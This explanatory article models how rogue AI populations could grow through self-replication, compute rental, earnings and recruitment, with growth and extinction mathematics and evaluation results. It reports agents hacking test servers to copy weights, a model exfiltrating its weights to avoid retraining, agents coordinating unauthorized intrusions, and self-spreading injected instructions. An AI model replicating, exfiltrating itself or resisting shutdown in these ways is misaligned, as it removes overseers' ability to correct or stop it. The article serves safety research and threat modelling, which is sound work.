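# Resource-accumulation models of autonomous replication and rogue AI populations

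## What these models track, and how they differ from attack trees

In autonomous replication, an AI system sets up more working AI systems without human help. It obtains money, computing power or access to other people's machines and uses them to get a model running. The new system can then do the same. A *rogue population* is a group of AI systems that run without the authorization of those responsible for them and can add more systems of the same kind. AI safety researchers study such populations because a group spread over many machines and owners cannot be shut down from a single point.

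Resource-accumulation models describe rogue AI systems much as an ecologist describes an animal population, tracking how many are active, how much money and compute (processing capacity) they hold, and how gains in one period affect their prospects in the next. This research is new and mostly theoretical. In *Ecology of AI Agents*, Crawley and Tanaka (2026) present their model as a prediction made before anyone has seen such a population grow rapidly.

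### Autonomous replication and adaptation

The older name for the concern is *autonomous replication and adaptation* (ARA), a term from ARC Evals, then the evaluations team of the Alignment Research Center and now the independent organization METR. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) used it for three abilities: acquiring resources, making copies of oneself, and adapting to unfamiliar problems in the real world. According to *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025), the ARC Evals team wrote twelve tasks that covered the main abilities. One task required the agent to write another language-model agent, and another required it to make that agent start again by itself whenever its machine restarted. The team did not test the whole process from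 end to end.

An ARC Evals researcher, writing in a personal capacity, then tried to turn the cluster into a threshold. The post, *Autonomous replication and adaptation*, imagines a system that starts with a machine, internet access, some money and its own weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model). The system meets the threshold if it can earn more than it spends on its upkeep, buy more compute, install itself there, and leave each copy with roughly the resources the original started with. The post proposes testing only the step from one copy to a few, and assumes that whatever works at that scale would work for many copies. Population models examine that assumption. Whether growth from one copy to three continues to three thousand depends on what happens to earnings, targets and losses along the way.

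Anthropic and OpenAI adopted the idea early. ARC Evals already had public partnerships with both when it announced its results in *ARC Evals new report*. According to Pan and colleagues, Anthropic's early interpretation gave more weight to offensive skills such as exploiting software flaws and deceiving people. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes how both companies later gave the concern lower priority. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy at first made autonomous replication a trigger for a stricter tier of safeguards, ASL-3. The 2024 version made it a "checkpoint" that did not require those safeguards, and the 2026 version dropped it from the ASL-3 thresholds. OpenAI moved it to a research category, where it no longer delays releases.

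METR introduced a "rogue replication" threat model in 2024. Air and colleagues describe it as treating agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a separate class of threat. *RepliBench* (Black, Stickland and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, splits the capability for autonomous replication into four domains: obtaining resources, getting model weights out, replicating onto compute, and persisting there. Anthropic's researchers returned to the subject in October 2026 with *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), which suggests that small models may be months away from spreading across cheap household devices, perhaps slowly, with a doubling time of days.

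### Fixed steps and changing odds

Security analysts often estimate the risk of an intrusion with an *attack tree*. The attacker's goal is the root, the steps toward it are the branches, and each step has a fixed probability. If every step must succeed, the analyst multiplies the probabilities. Suppose a rogue system has to earn some money, obtain a machine and get a working copy running on it, and each step succeeds 30% of the time. The chance that an attempt produces a running copy is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027, or 2.7%.

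Air and colleagues, at Palisade Research, collected real data of this form. They set language-model agents against deliberately vulnerable servers and logged how many runs reached each milestone. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), attempted the task without refusing in 47 runs and gained full control of the server in 30. In 15 of those it launched a helper agent to do the copying. Of these helpers, 12 found the model files and 9 transferred them, and all 9 transfers produced a replica that answered requests. The step rates necessarily multiply to 9/47, or 19%, because each rate counts only the runs that had passed the milestone before it. The product is therefore no evidence that the same rates would hold on the next attempt. Against a second server the overall rate was 9%, and the runs did not all follow the same sequence of steps. Only 90 runs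 logged in with stolen credentials, but 107 gained full control, because the flaw in that server let agents skip the login.

A *stateful* model carries quantities, together called its *state*, from one step to the next. Suppose each success in the same three steps leaves enough money for one spare try at the next step. The first step still has one try, with a 30% chance of success. The other two steps have two tries each, and the chance that at least one of the two works is 1 − 0.7² = 51%. The overall chance becomes 0.3 × 0.51 × 0.51 = 7.8%, nearly three times the tree's figure, although each try is no more likely to succeed. With two spare tries at each later step, it is 12.9%. As the number of spare tries grows, it approaches 30%, the chance of the first step, which has no earlier success to fund a retry.

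State can also lower the attacker's chances. If a failed try alerts the defenders, so that the retry succeeds only 15% of the time, each later step succeeds with probability 1 − 0.7 × 0.85 = 40.5%, and the overall chance of success falls back to 4.9%.

The arithmetic changes more when gains flow back to the beginning. Let success at the opening step pay for three complete new runs, whatever becomes of the current one. Each run then brings 0.9 further runs on average, and one initial run leads to ten in expectation, counting itself. The expected number of copies rises tenfold, from 0.027 to 0.27. The chance of getting any copy at all rises much less. Write F for the chance that a run, together with everything it pays for, yields no copy:

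F = 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.91 × F³

Here 0.7 is the chance of failing at once, and 0.91 is the chance that a run that earns money still fails at one of the two later steps. The solution is F ≈ 0.897, so the chance of at least one copy is 10.3%. Most initial runs earn nothing, and the copies are concentrated in the minority that do earn money. If the opening step paid for four runs, each run would lead to 1.2 more on average, and the expected number of runs would grow without limit. The basic growth equation makes this break-even condition precise.

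An attack tree can represent retries with a separate branch for each spare try, and it then also gives 7.8%. This works for any fixed number of tries, but it becomes impractical when earlier gains determine the number of tries and that number has no upper limit.

The more serious objection is that retries help only if the 30% reflects luck. If instead three servers in ten have an exploitable flaw and the rest do not, a second try at the same server adds nothing. The failures that Air and colleagues logged seem to be partly bad luck. Once the helper agent had started, runs typically failed because the agent ran out of room for text or a transfer timed out, and a second try may well avoid either problem. But every server in their tests was vulnerable by design. Outside the tests, they expect the main bottleneck to be finding a reachable, exploitable machine with suitable graphics processors.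 Money for retries helps with that only if it pays for a wider search.

The two methods can be nested. Crawley and Tanaka treat each attempt to add a system as a search with several steps: spotting an opportunity, obtaining access, acquiring a model, software and compute, configuring the new system, and checking that it runs. For a system acting alone, a single success probability, q, summarizes all these steps. The population model uses q to calculate what happens when many systems make repeated attempts. Where systems pool their efforts, a joint success probability, p, replaces q and can rise with the size of the group.

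### The state variables and the loops between them

Five quantities recur in this literature: money, compute, the number of active systems, their capability, and what the defenders know. In the loop behind the ARC Evals threshold, money buys compute, compute runs more systems, and more systems earn more money. A shorter loop doesn't involve money. Active systems take over machines and use them to run more systems, which take over more machines. Another loop involves capability. A larger group can divide the work and share discoveries, so its next joint attempt is more likely to succeed. Money and compute can also go into research that improves the systems.

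Those loops all speed growth, but defenders' knowledge slows it. Replication leaves traces, which Air and colleagues say include large file transfers, unusual use of graphics processors and network scanning. More systems leave more traces for defenders to find, and defenders who understand those traces can shut systems down and close the routes by which new ones arrive. Scarcity also slows growth, because a machine already taken or a job already filled is unavailable to the next system.

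Published models track only some of this. Crawley and Tanaka update only the population size N from one period to the next. They treat everything else as constant, including the yield κ (the average number of additions per existing member when an attempt succeeds) and the loss fraction μ (the share of members lost in one attempt period). They note that κ would have to vary with N once compute, credentials or recruitable systems ran short, and that μ would have to vary if larger populations drew more detection. The model has no variable for money, so a system that exhausts its budget counts toward μ. This keeps the equation simple, but it cannot represent a population that saves money and uses it to survive later shortfalls.

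Models that track other variables reveal other dangers. *Evolutionary AI Control* (Cadotte, 2026) tracks the make-up of the population across generations, because successors can inherit altered instructions or weights, so two populations of equal size can have different futures. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) adds the human population, whose help affects how well AI systems reproduce. Lo and Zhao also emphasize that systems with the same weights and infrastructure may fail together, which a constant loss fraction does not capture. Losing a tenth of the members every month and running a one-in-ten monthly risk of losing all of them have the same average loss, but a growing population can survive the steady losses indefinitely, while the shared failure will eventually end it.

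### What counts as a unit

Crawley and Tanaka define an AI population as a set of active AI systems and a *unit* as one member of that set. Each unit has a specified configuration: a model, tools, a resource budget, and a way of recording memory and activity. The population gains a unit when a new or existing AI system joins it and "can contribute to later attempts to add units". Machines, processes and API calls (single requests to a model that a provider hosts) do not count as units.

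A copied weight file does not by itself count as a new member of the population. In the Palisade experiments, agents built on the smaller Qwen3.6-27B moved the weights to the target in 27 of 48 runs that did not end in refusal, but only 16 of those 27 ended with a model answering requests. Counting files would therefore give 27 new members. Even 16 may be too high, because Air and colleagues scored a run as successful whether or not the replica could attack another server. Likewise, a captured machine or stolen credential is only an input until an active system uses it.

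A controller and its subagents count as one unit when they act as one system. Ten controllers with a hundred subagents each would be 10 units, or 1,010 if every subagent began to act independently. Whether they act as one system is a matter of judgment, so observers' counts could differ a hundredfold. This matters less if observers count the population of interest and the tested population in the same way, because Crawley and Tanaka's formula for joint success uses the ratio between the two.

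Recruitment is the hardest case because nobody copies anything. Crawley and Tanaka cite the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident of 2026, in which agents inside OpenAI's infrastructure used a message board to share discoveries about vulnerabilities and coordinate unauthorized attacks on outside systems. Lo and Zhao report that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents in a capability evaluation took part in the intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. Under the definition, an agent recruited through the board becomes a unit only if it can help recruit others. Joining an intrusion does not by itself meet that condition, so the 700 participants are not necessarily units.

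### Four ways to add a unit

A system can copy its own weights to another machine and start them there. For a closed model, this requires getting the weights out of the developer's environment. An open-weight model running on a captured server already has access to its weights, and once the copy works, it needs nothing else from outside.

A new unit can instead run some other open-weight model. Claude and GPT agents in the Palisade tests had no access to their own weights and installed Qwen on the target. The new unit may then be weaker than the one that created it. This makes Crawley and Tanaka's assumption that the mix of configurations stays fixed as the population grows less plausible. If a strong system adds many weak ones, N rises while the average success probability falls.

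A new unit that runs on someone else's API access needs neither weights nor graphics processors of its own. It can be as capable as any model the provider sells, but it lasts only until the provider or the account's owner revokes the access. A recruited agent comes with its own model and compute, which its operator keeps paying for.

Many self-replication tests cover only part of what these models track. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as deploying a complete working replica, with weights, application code and runtime environment. This definition covers a system copying itself, but an AI system that fails such a test might still add units through a stolen account or by recruitment.

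### Populations people release and populations an AI starts

Air and colleagues distinguish deliberate deployment by people from replication that an AI starts on its own. This follows a broader distinction in the textbook chapter *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) between misuse, where a human intends the harm, and misalignment, where the system pursues something its makers did not want.

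Whether a person releases the agent or the population starts itself matters for a resource-accumulation model because *capability*, whether a system can replicate if it tries, differs from *propensity*, whether it tries. A person who releases a replicating agent supplies the intent, and can fine-tune an open-weight model until it stops refusing. For a self-started population, propensity is a separate factor, and the evidence on it is mixed. Air and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute has not seen a model try to replicate unprompted in its tests, although the capability it measured rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. Models have made attempts under particular pressures. In one experiment they cite, Claude 3 Opus exfiltrated its weights in 35–80% of trials after fine-tuning on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests, compared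 with 0.5% in the control condition. Low propensity in an ordinary test is only partly reassuring, because a rare behavior still occurs if enough copies run for long enough.

The starting conditions also differ. A person can launch many units at once, give them money, and launch more if they die out. The hardware is cheap to rent. Air and colleagues put the price at $1–2 an hour for the single graphics processor their smaller models needed. A frontier system acting for itself has to get its weights out or recreate them, and may need specialized machines to run them. After launch, the same growth equation can describe either kind of population, with different starting values and a different inflow of new units from outside.

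Some populations would not be clearly authorized or rogue. Cadotte describes a coding agent whose operator allows it to copy itself for large tasks. Each copy inherits its parent's instructions and working notes and can revise them, and a small fraction of the copies begin to spawn outside the authorized environment. The operator allowed copying but did not approve those copies, so a single family of agents then includes both authorized and rogue members.

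## The basic growth equation: break-even, doubling time and extinction

A rogue population grows when it adds units faster than it loses them. In the simplest model the units do not help one another. Each makes its own attempts to add units, with the same chance of success whether the population has ten members or ten thousand. (Groups whose success rises with their size need a different equation.) Crawley and Tanaka write this independent case as

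τ dN/dt = N(κq − μ)

As before, N is the population size, κ the yield, q the success probability and μ the loss fraction. The new symbols are dN/dt, the rate at which N changes, and τ, the average length of one attempt. In each period of length τ, every unit makes one attempt, so the N units add κqN units on average, while the population loses μN. The right-hand side is additions minus losses, and the τ on the left converts a change per attempt into a change per day or week.

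If κ, q, μ and τ stay fixed, the population grows or shrinks exponentially:

N(t) = N(0) exp[(κq − μ)t/τ]

If each attempt takes one week and κ = 1, q = 0.3 and μ = 0.2, a population of 100 units gains about 30 units in the first week and loses about 20. These parameter values are illustrative and do not come from any measured population.

### Break-even and the reproduction number

The population breaks even when additions equal losses, at q = μ/κ, which is a success probability of 0.2 in the example. This threshold does not depend on population size, because doubling N doubles both additions and losses. At a success probability of 15%, the population will shrink whether it starts with a thousand units or one. If κ is smaller than μ, it shrinks even when every attempt succeeds.

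A replication test measures q at best. The larger Qwen model that Air and colleagues tested produced a working replica in 19% of its attempts on one server. If that rate held outside the laboratory, and each success added one full unit, the population would break even when it lost 19% of its members per attempt. The test does not show whether real losses would be higher or lower.

The *reproduction number*, R, is the average number of units that one unit adds before it is lost. A unit with a 0.2 chance of loss each week lasts five weeks on average. If it adds 0.3 units a week, R is 1.5. In general, R = κq/μ, which is above 1 exactly when q is above break-even.

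### Doubling time near break-even

The doubling time follows from the exponential solution:

doubling time = τ ln 2/(κq − μ)

Since ln 2 is about 0.693, the example population doubles in 0.693/0.1 = 6.9 weeks. If the loss fraction rises from 0.2 to 0.25, doubling takes 13.9 weeks. At 0.3, growth stops, and at 0.35 the population halves every 13.9 weeks. Over a year, ten units grow to about 1,800 with losses of 0.2 and to about 135 with losses of 0.25. With losses of 0.3 they remain at ten, and with losses of 0.35 the expected number falls below one.

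Forecasts are this sensitive to error near break-even because the growth rate there is a small difference between two larger numbers. The same error hardly matters far from break-even. With κ = 4 and everything else unchanged, raising μ from 0.2 to 0.25 increases the doubling time from 0.69 to 0.73 weeks.

A test with an ordinary number of attempts cannot show whether a system is above or below break-even. If an evaluator sees 15 successes in 50 attempts, the 95% confidence interval for q runs from about 18% to 45%. With κ = 1 and μ = 0.2, the population shrinks slowly at the low end of that range and doubles in under three weeks at the high end.

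The equation also treats additions and losses as continuous. If every attempt instead finished at the end of the week, the example population would grow by exactly 10% a week and double in 7.3 weeks. The correction is minor when growth is slow, but for the population with κ = 4, the doubling time would rise from 0.69 weeks to a full week.

### Why small populations die out by chance

N(t) is an average over many possible histories, and a small population can die out even while the average grows. Suppose that units arrive one at a time and that each unit's luck is independent of the others'. Statisticians call this a *birth–death process*. Let s be the probability that one founder's line, meaning the founder and all its descendants, eventually dies out. Either the founder disappears before adding anything, with probability μ/(κq + μ) = 0.4, or it first adds a second unit, with probability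 0.6. In the latter case the line ends only if both units' lines end, which has probability s². So

s = 0.4 + 0.6s²

The solutions are 1 and 2/3. The smaller one applies whenever R is above 1, and its general formula is s = μ/(κq), or 1/R. A population that doubles every seven weeks on average therefore has a two-in-three chance of dying out when it starts from a single unit. By the tenth week, 56% of lines have ended, and only another 11% end after that. A year after the start, the average across all lines is about 180 units, but two-thirds of lines have none and the survivors average about 540.

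When R is below 1, extinction is certain because, as Cadotte explains, the expected size of the line shrinks toward zero, and the chance that any member remains cannot exceed that expected size. When R is exactly 1, every line still dies out eventually, even though the expected size stays constant.

More founders make failure much less likely. If ten independent founders each fail with probability 2/3, all ten fail with probability (2/3)¹⁰, or about 0.02.

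*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) illustrates this redundancy with a simulation of a malicious instruction that passes between AI assistants through the documents their users share. The analogy is only partial, because the instruction takes over existing assistants and does not create new systems. Each of the 12 runs had 30 assistants, three of which received infected documents at the start. Four of the 36 starting assistants never adopted the instruction, but it spread in all 12 runs. In ten runs, a single starting document accounted for more than half of the infections, so the extra starting points mostly served as backups in case one failed.

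The same runs cast doubt on the assumption that units arrive one at a time. Of the infected assistants, 53% infected nobody, while the most prolific 20% caused 69% of the transmissions. Such uneven reproduction makes extinction more likely at the same average growth. Suppose success is ten times rarer (q = 0.03) but adds ten units (κ = 10). R is still 1.5 and the doubling time is still 6.9 weeks, but one founder's line now dies out with probability 0.92, and the lines of ten founders all die out with probability 0.46.

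### Losses that units share

Multiplying the ten founders' chances of failure together is valid only if they fail independently. If all ten run on one stolen account, closing that account removes them all. If they all depend on one software flaw, one patch can stop them all from adding units. If there is a 10% chance that one such event ends the whole population while it is small, the chance of total failure rises from about 2% to about 12%, and adding founders cannot bring it below 10%.

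This qualifies a claim by Air and colleagues, who write that once an agent has left its original infrastructure and begun to replicate, "there is no single off switch". That is plausible for units on separately owned machines that they reached by different routes, but much less so for units that share a provider or a flaw. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes an experimental worm that lacks both weak points. Its AI agent selects attacks to suit each target and runs on a local model, so there is no outside API for a provider to disable. One patch or one closed account would then remove only part of the population. The copies still share a model, however, so Lo and Zhao's warning that systems with the same weights may fail together applies to them.

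Shocks can also be correlated over time. Cadotte shows that two populations can face the same odds in every generation and still have different chances of reaching a given size by a deadline. For example, a population might double in a good month and halve in a bad one, with the first month equally likely to be either. If every later month is like the first, the population has an even chance of reaching 16 times its starting size after four months. If good and bad months alternate, it never exceeds twice its starting size.

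### Scarcity and carrying capacity

Exponential growth cannot continue once usable machines, paying work or targets run short. The simplest way to represent this is to let κ fall in a straight line as the population fills the available places. If there are M usable machines, κ becomes κ(1 − N/M), and the growth equation turns into the *logistic equation*:

τ dN/dt = (κq − μ)N(1 − N/K), where K = M(1 − 1/R)

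K is the *carrying capacity*, and R is the reproduction number before scarcity sets in. With R = 1.5 and 30,000 usable machines, K is 10,000. The population levels off with two-thirds of the machines still free, because by then it finds new machines only as fast as it loses old ones. Raising μ from 0.2 to 0.25 halves the initial growth rate and also halves K, to 5,000.

Early growth is almost no help in predicting where the ceiling lies. Starting from ten units, the exponential equation gives 135 units after 26 weeks and the logistic equation gives 133, so an observer who fitted a curve to that period could not tell which equation growth would follow. After 100 weeks, the exponential equation gives 220,000 units and the logistic equation about 9,600.

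R declines as a population fills its environment, and at K it equals 1. In the 30-assistant runs of *Share-Borne AI Virus*, each assistant infected during the first 15 time steps infected an average of between 1.3 and 2.1 others, depending on the model. Those infected in the next 15 steps infected an average of between 0.4 and 0.9. Part of that drop occurred only because assistants infected later had less time to infect others before the run ended. The total number of infected assistants rose in roughly a straight line, by about one every two steps, rather than along a logistic curve, because the spread depended on how often users exchanged documents.

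### What a reproduction number leaves out

R has no unit of time. Parag, Thompson and Donnelly (2022) point out in *Are epidemic growth rates more informative than reproduction numbers?* that R = 2 means an epidemic roughly doubles with each generation of infections, but doesn't show how long a generation takes. R does show what share of replication defenders would have to prevent for the population to shrink, which is more than half at R = 2 and more than a third at R = 1.5. The doubling time shows how quickly they would have to act.

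The two quantities can change independently, as these illustrative cases show. All of the cases assume that attempts last one week and units arrive one at a time.

| Units added per unit per week (κq) | Weekly loss fraction (μ) | R | Doubling time | One founder's line dies out | Ten founders' lines all die out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.5 | 6.9 weeks | 67% | 2% |
| 0.30 | 0.25 | 1.2 | 13.9 weeks | 83% | 16% |
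| 0.03 | 0.02 | 1.5 | 69 weeks | 67% | 2% |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 1.125 | 6.9 weeks | 89% | 31% |

The *generation interval*, the time from when a unit starts to when it adds another unit, links R to the speed of growth. Parag and colleagues note that in a simple epidemic model, the growth rate is (R − 1) divided by the mean generation interval. For the example population this is 0.5/5 = 0.1 per week, as before. The growth rate also depends on how much the intervals vary. *Scenario-driven shifts in future Usutu and West Nile virus outbreak characteristics*, a study of two mosquito-borne viruses, uses the formula for equal intervals, R = exp(rT), where r is the growth rate and T the interval. With R = 1.5 and every interval exactly five weeks, the population would double in 8.5 weeks instead of 6.9.

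The choice of time step can also cause errors, because μ is the loss per attempt, not per week. If the units learn to make each attempt in half a week while defenders still remove 20% of them per week, μ falls to about 0.1, R rises from 1.5 to 3, and the doubling time drops to 1.7 weeks. A forecaster who shortened τ but left μ at 0.2 would calculate a doubling time of 3.5 weeks and miss the change in R.

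*AgentWorm* (2026) shows how much R depends on assumptions about contacts and losses. The only input it measured was the success rate, meaning how often a self-spreading instruction took hold in an AI assistant, carried out its task and spread onward. This ranged from 40% to 84% across five models. The paper then assumed that each infected assistant meets five others per cycle of interaction, which gives 2.0 to 4.2 new infections per cycle. It also assumed that operators clean up 5% of infections per cycle, which gives an R of 21 to 32 over the life of an infection. If operators clean up half of the infections per cycle, the same formula gives only about 1.6 to 2.4. If each infected assistant also meets only one other per cycle, R at the average success rate falls to 0.7 and the infection dies out.

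Break-even depends on how many new infections each infection causes over its lifetime. *AgentWorm* also calls the number caused per cycle a reproduction number and treats any value above 1 as guaranteeing an outbreak. At a cleanup rate of 5%, an infection lasts 20 cycles on average, so one that caused only half a new infection per cycle would cause ten before it ended.

### Computer worms and botnets

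Researchers applied this mathematics to computer worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, long before AI agents existed. *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time* (Staniford, Paxson and Weaver) derived a model from the spread of the Code Red worm in July 2001. In the simplest worm models, infected machines contact others at random and find fewer uninfected ones as the worm spreads, which produces logistic growth. These models leave out losses, which is reasonable for a worm that spreads faster than anyone can remove it. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reported that Slammer doubled every 8.5 seconds at first and infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. A rogue AI population that took days to double, as Zhou and Freeman suggest for small models on household devices, would give defenders time to remove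 units as it grew, so a model of its growth should include losses from the start.

Other models of computer viruses include losses, and they have a break-even point like the one above. According to *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), Kephart and White found that an infection persists only above a threshold set by the rates of contact and cure. In scale-free networks, where a few machines have very many connections, that threshold falls toward zero. Similarly, if a few AI units had far more reach than the rest, a calculation based on the average unit could predict decline for a population that would persist.

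Botnets, networks of hijacked machines under common control, are a closer parallel than fast worms. Staniford and colleagues considered how attackers could control and update a worm after release, and estimated that a slow, hard-to-detect worm could compromise 10 million machines or more. Later botnet models distinguish a compromised machine from one that has joined the botnet's control network, and Crawley and Tanaka drew on that distinction to define a unit. In the growth equation, compromised machines that never run a working AI system add nothing to κ, and the time needed to turn the others into working units counts toward τ.

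## Earning money to pay for more copies

A unit that rents its machine has to earn the rent, and it can put any surplus toward a second machine and another unit. In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) say that an agent funds itself once its expected revenue covers its operating costs, and that it can reproduce once its savings exceed a replication budget.

### From dollars to doubling time

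A small equation turns those thresholds into a rate of growth. It is only an illustration and does not come from a published model:

growth rate per day = s(r − c)/F

Here r is a unit's daily earnings, c is its daily running cost, F is the cost of starting a new unit, and s is the share of the surplus spent on new units. F includes the cost of failed attempts to find a machine and the cash a new unit needs before its first customer pays.

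Air and colleagues give a price of $1–2 an hour for one A100 graphics processor. At the midpoint, the running cost c is about $36 a day. If a new unit costs F = $300 and the whole surplus goes into new units, a unit that earns $50 a day has $14 left over, so the population grows by 14/300, or 4.7%, a day and doubles in about 15 days. Doubling takes about 52 days if each unit earns $40 a day, and the population shrinks if each earns less than $36.

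The rent matters as much as the earnings. The table gives doubling times across the same price range, with F and s unchanged.

| Earnings per unit per day | Rent of $1 an hour | Rent of $1.50 an hour | Rent of $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | 13 days | 52 days | shrinks |
| $50 | 8 days | 15 days | 104 days |
| $100 | 2.7 days | 3.2 days | 4.0 days |

The equation works less well for decline, because nobody refunds the start-up cost when a unit starts losing money. At earnings of $30 a day, the formula gives a decline of only 2% a day, but in practice the population would live on its savings and then collapse. Once the savings were gone, it could pay for only 30 of every 36 machines and would lose a sixth of its units each time the rent was due. A cautious population would therefore keep some of its earnings in reserve. With s = 0.5, units that earn $50 a day take 30 days to double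 their number, but after 36 days a unit has saved enough to survive a week without income.

Shutdowns also slow growth. If a fraction m of the units disappears each day, the growth rate becomes s(r − c)/F − m. When s is 1, the reproduction number R is a unit's average lifetime divided by the time it needs to earn back F. That time is 21 days at earnings of $50 and 75 days at $40. If 2% of units disappear each day, the average unit lasts 50 days, so a population earning $50 a unit grows, with an R of 2.3, while one earning $40 a unit dies out.

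Qu and colleagues distinguish agents with independent wallets from agents that share one, and this difference affects how fast the population grows. With a shared wallet, a large population can buy new units every day and doubles in the 15 days calculated above. If each unit saves alone, it can't buy a new unit until it has $300, and the population doubles every 21 days. However, a developer who controls the shared wallet can stop the growth by withdrawing the money.

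### Matching earnings to costs

Qu and colleagues include in c the rent of a graphics processor, outside tools, storage, transaction fees and the cost of failed attempts. One processor can often serve several agents at once, which lowers the cost per agent.

The $36 figure applies to models small enough to run on a single A100. The biggest model that Air and colleagues ran needs two H100 processors, which cost $5–8 an hour in total, or $120–192 a day, so it must earn three to five times as much to break even. Most of the evidence on what agents can earn comes from far larger commercial models, and a small model may be unable to earn as much. Estimating growth requires r and c for the same system, but Qu and colleagues found no comprehensive benchmark that measures both revenue and operating cost.

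### Simulated shops

The longest-running test of business skill is Vending-Bench 2, a simulation in which an agent manages a vending machine for a simulated year. Andon Labs, a company that tests how AI agents run businesses, built it. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the agent sets prices, orders stock and negotiates with suppliers, some of whom try to cheat it. Deliveries fail and customers demand refunds. The score is the agent's bank balance at the end of the year, averaged over five runs.

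Scores have risen quickly. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* gives balances of $3,591 for GPT-5.2, $5,478 for Gemini 3 and $8,017 for Claude Opus 4.6. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports a later contest between three models, in which Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance, $11,182. That is about $31 per simulated day, still less than the rent of one A100 at the midpoint price. Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy would make about $63,000 a year, or $173 a day.

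These balances are a poor estimate of r. A single vending machine has limited sales, however skilled its manager, and an agent outside the simulation could look for a better business. The balances may also account for some of the agent's running costs. An unofficial summary, *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, lists a charge of $100 per million output tokens (the pieces of text a model produces) among the conditions in the agent's instructions.

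### Real shops with human help

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs let a version of Claude, nicknamed Claudius, run a small shop with real customers in Anthropic's San Francisco office. It lost money in the first phase, partly because employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes far below cost. Anthropic concluded that it made too many mistakes to run the shop successfully.

The second phase went better. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes newer models, better tools for research and record-keeping, and a rule that Claudius check prices and delivery times before making an offer. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared. A second agent, acting as chief executive, reported revenue of $408.75 on one day, though its message miscalculated the gap to its quarterly target by $64.

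People still did much of the work, including delivering the goods, stocking the shelves and getting the agents out of trouble with customers who had tricked them. Claudius had no access to a payment interface, so a person checked every purchase. A rogue unit would have to hire people for the physical tasks, do without a friendly supervisor and deal with customers trying to cheat it. In a test in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom, according to Futurism, an agent with a starting balance of $1,000 ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin.

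Andon Labs has since opened a full shop in San Francisco, Andon Market, run by an agent called Luna. Accounting Today's *An AI agent takes over a store and orders too many candles* reports that Luna received a budget of $100,000 and had lost about $13,000. Luna estimated that the shop needed about $500 a day to break even, half of it to cover the rent of $7,500 a month. In September, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relayed a report by the news site SFGate that described the shop as having no customers and losing money fast. The shop's losses are weak evidence about online work, for which a unit needs no premises, but they suggest that a better score in a simulated shop may not lead to a profit in a real one.

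### Freelance work

Online freelance work suits a unit better because the unit can deliver the product as a file. The Remote Labor Index tests agents on such work. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* describes the benchmark's 240 real projects, which come from 23 fields, including architecture, animation and data analysis, and took professionals more than 6,000 hours in total. Human judges compare each result with the one a professional delivered, and the *automation rate* is the share of projects on which they judge the agent's work to be at least as good.

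The best agent reached 2.5% when the index appeared. Less than a year later, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5.

The same results allow a rough comparison of income with cost. The Decoder puts the combined value of the projects at $144,000, an average of $600 each. If an agent attempted every project and clients paid full price for acceptable work only, Fable 5 would earn about $95 per attempt, Opus 4.8 about $50 and GPT-5.5 about $38. The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 to spend up to $150 on a project and the other two up to $50. At those limits, Fable 5 would lose about $55 per attempt, GPT-5.5 would lose about $12, and Opus 4.8 would roughly break even. Their actual costs were lower, because the testers set the limits high enough for most projects to finish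 within them. Fable 5 would make a profit if its average cost was below about $95, or even at the $150 limit if its success rate doubled.

This calculation assumes that agents succeed as often on expensive projects as on cheap ones. That seems reasonable, since success rates were no lower on projects that had taken the professionals longer.

An agent could do better by accepting only the jobs it does well, but it would have to recognize those jobs. The Center for AI Safety found that agents tend to overrate their own work. It also built an automated judge, which accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's results, while human judges accepted 6.25%. An agent with such poor judgment would deliver a lot of bad work, and clients would stop hiring it.

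The index also leaves out much of what a freelancer does to get paid, such as finding the client, agreeing on a price and collecting the money. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) makes a similar point about three such benchmarks, whose tasks are so well defined and self-contained that a high score would not show that an agent could do a whole job.

### Agents that live on a budget

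The most direct evidence would come from agents that pay for their own computing with money they earn from strangers, but there is very little of it. Qu and colleagues cite a report of an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. That is about $29 a day, enough to rent an A100 at the lowest price in the range but not at the midpoint. The $200 is revenue before costs, and one week doesn't show whether the income would have lasted.

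Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026), in *OpenLife*, ran a longer experiment in which six agents were online for about twelve weeks, each with a fixed monthly budget. Every call to a language model used up part of the budget, and an agent that spent it all counted as dead. The agents had no assigned task beyond staying in existence. They earned a first income from outside, but the researchers repaired failures for them and do not claim they were fully autonomous.

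The agents mostly had trouble with other people's platforms. Sites blocked their attempts to make money, logins failed, and their mass posts attracted little interest beyond one complaint that they were "slop". Masumori and colleagues created the agents' accounts because an agent cannot obtain an identity or a wallet by itself. Early on, the agents also wasted money. One woke every five minutes, at a few cents each time, and spent most of its daily budget on waking up and going back to sleep.

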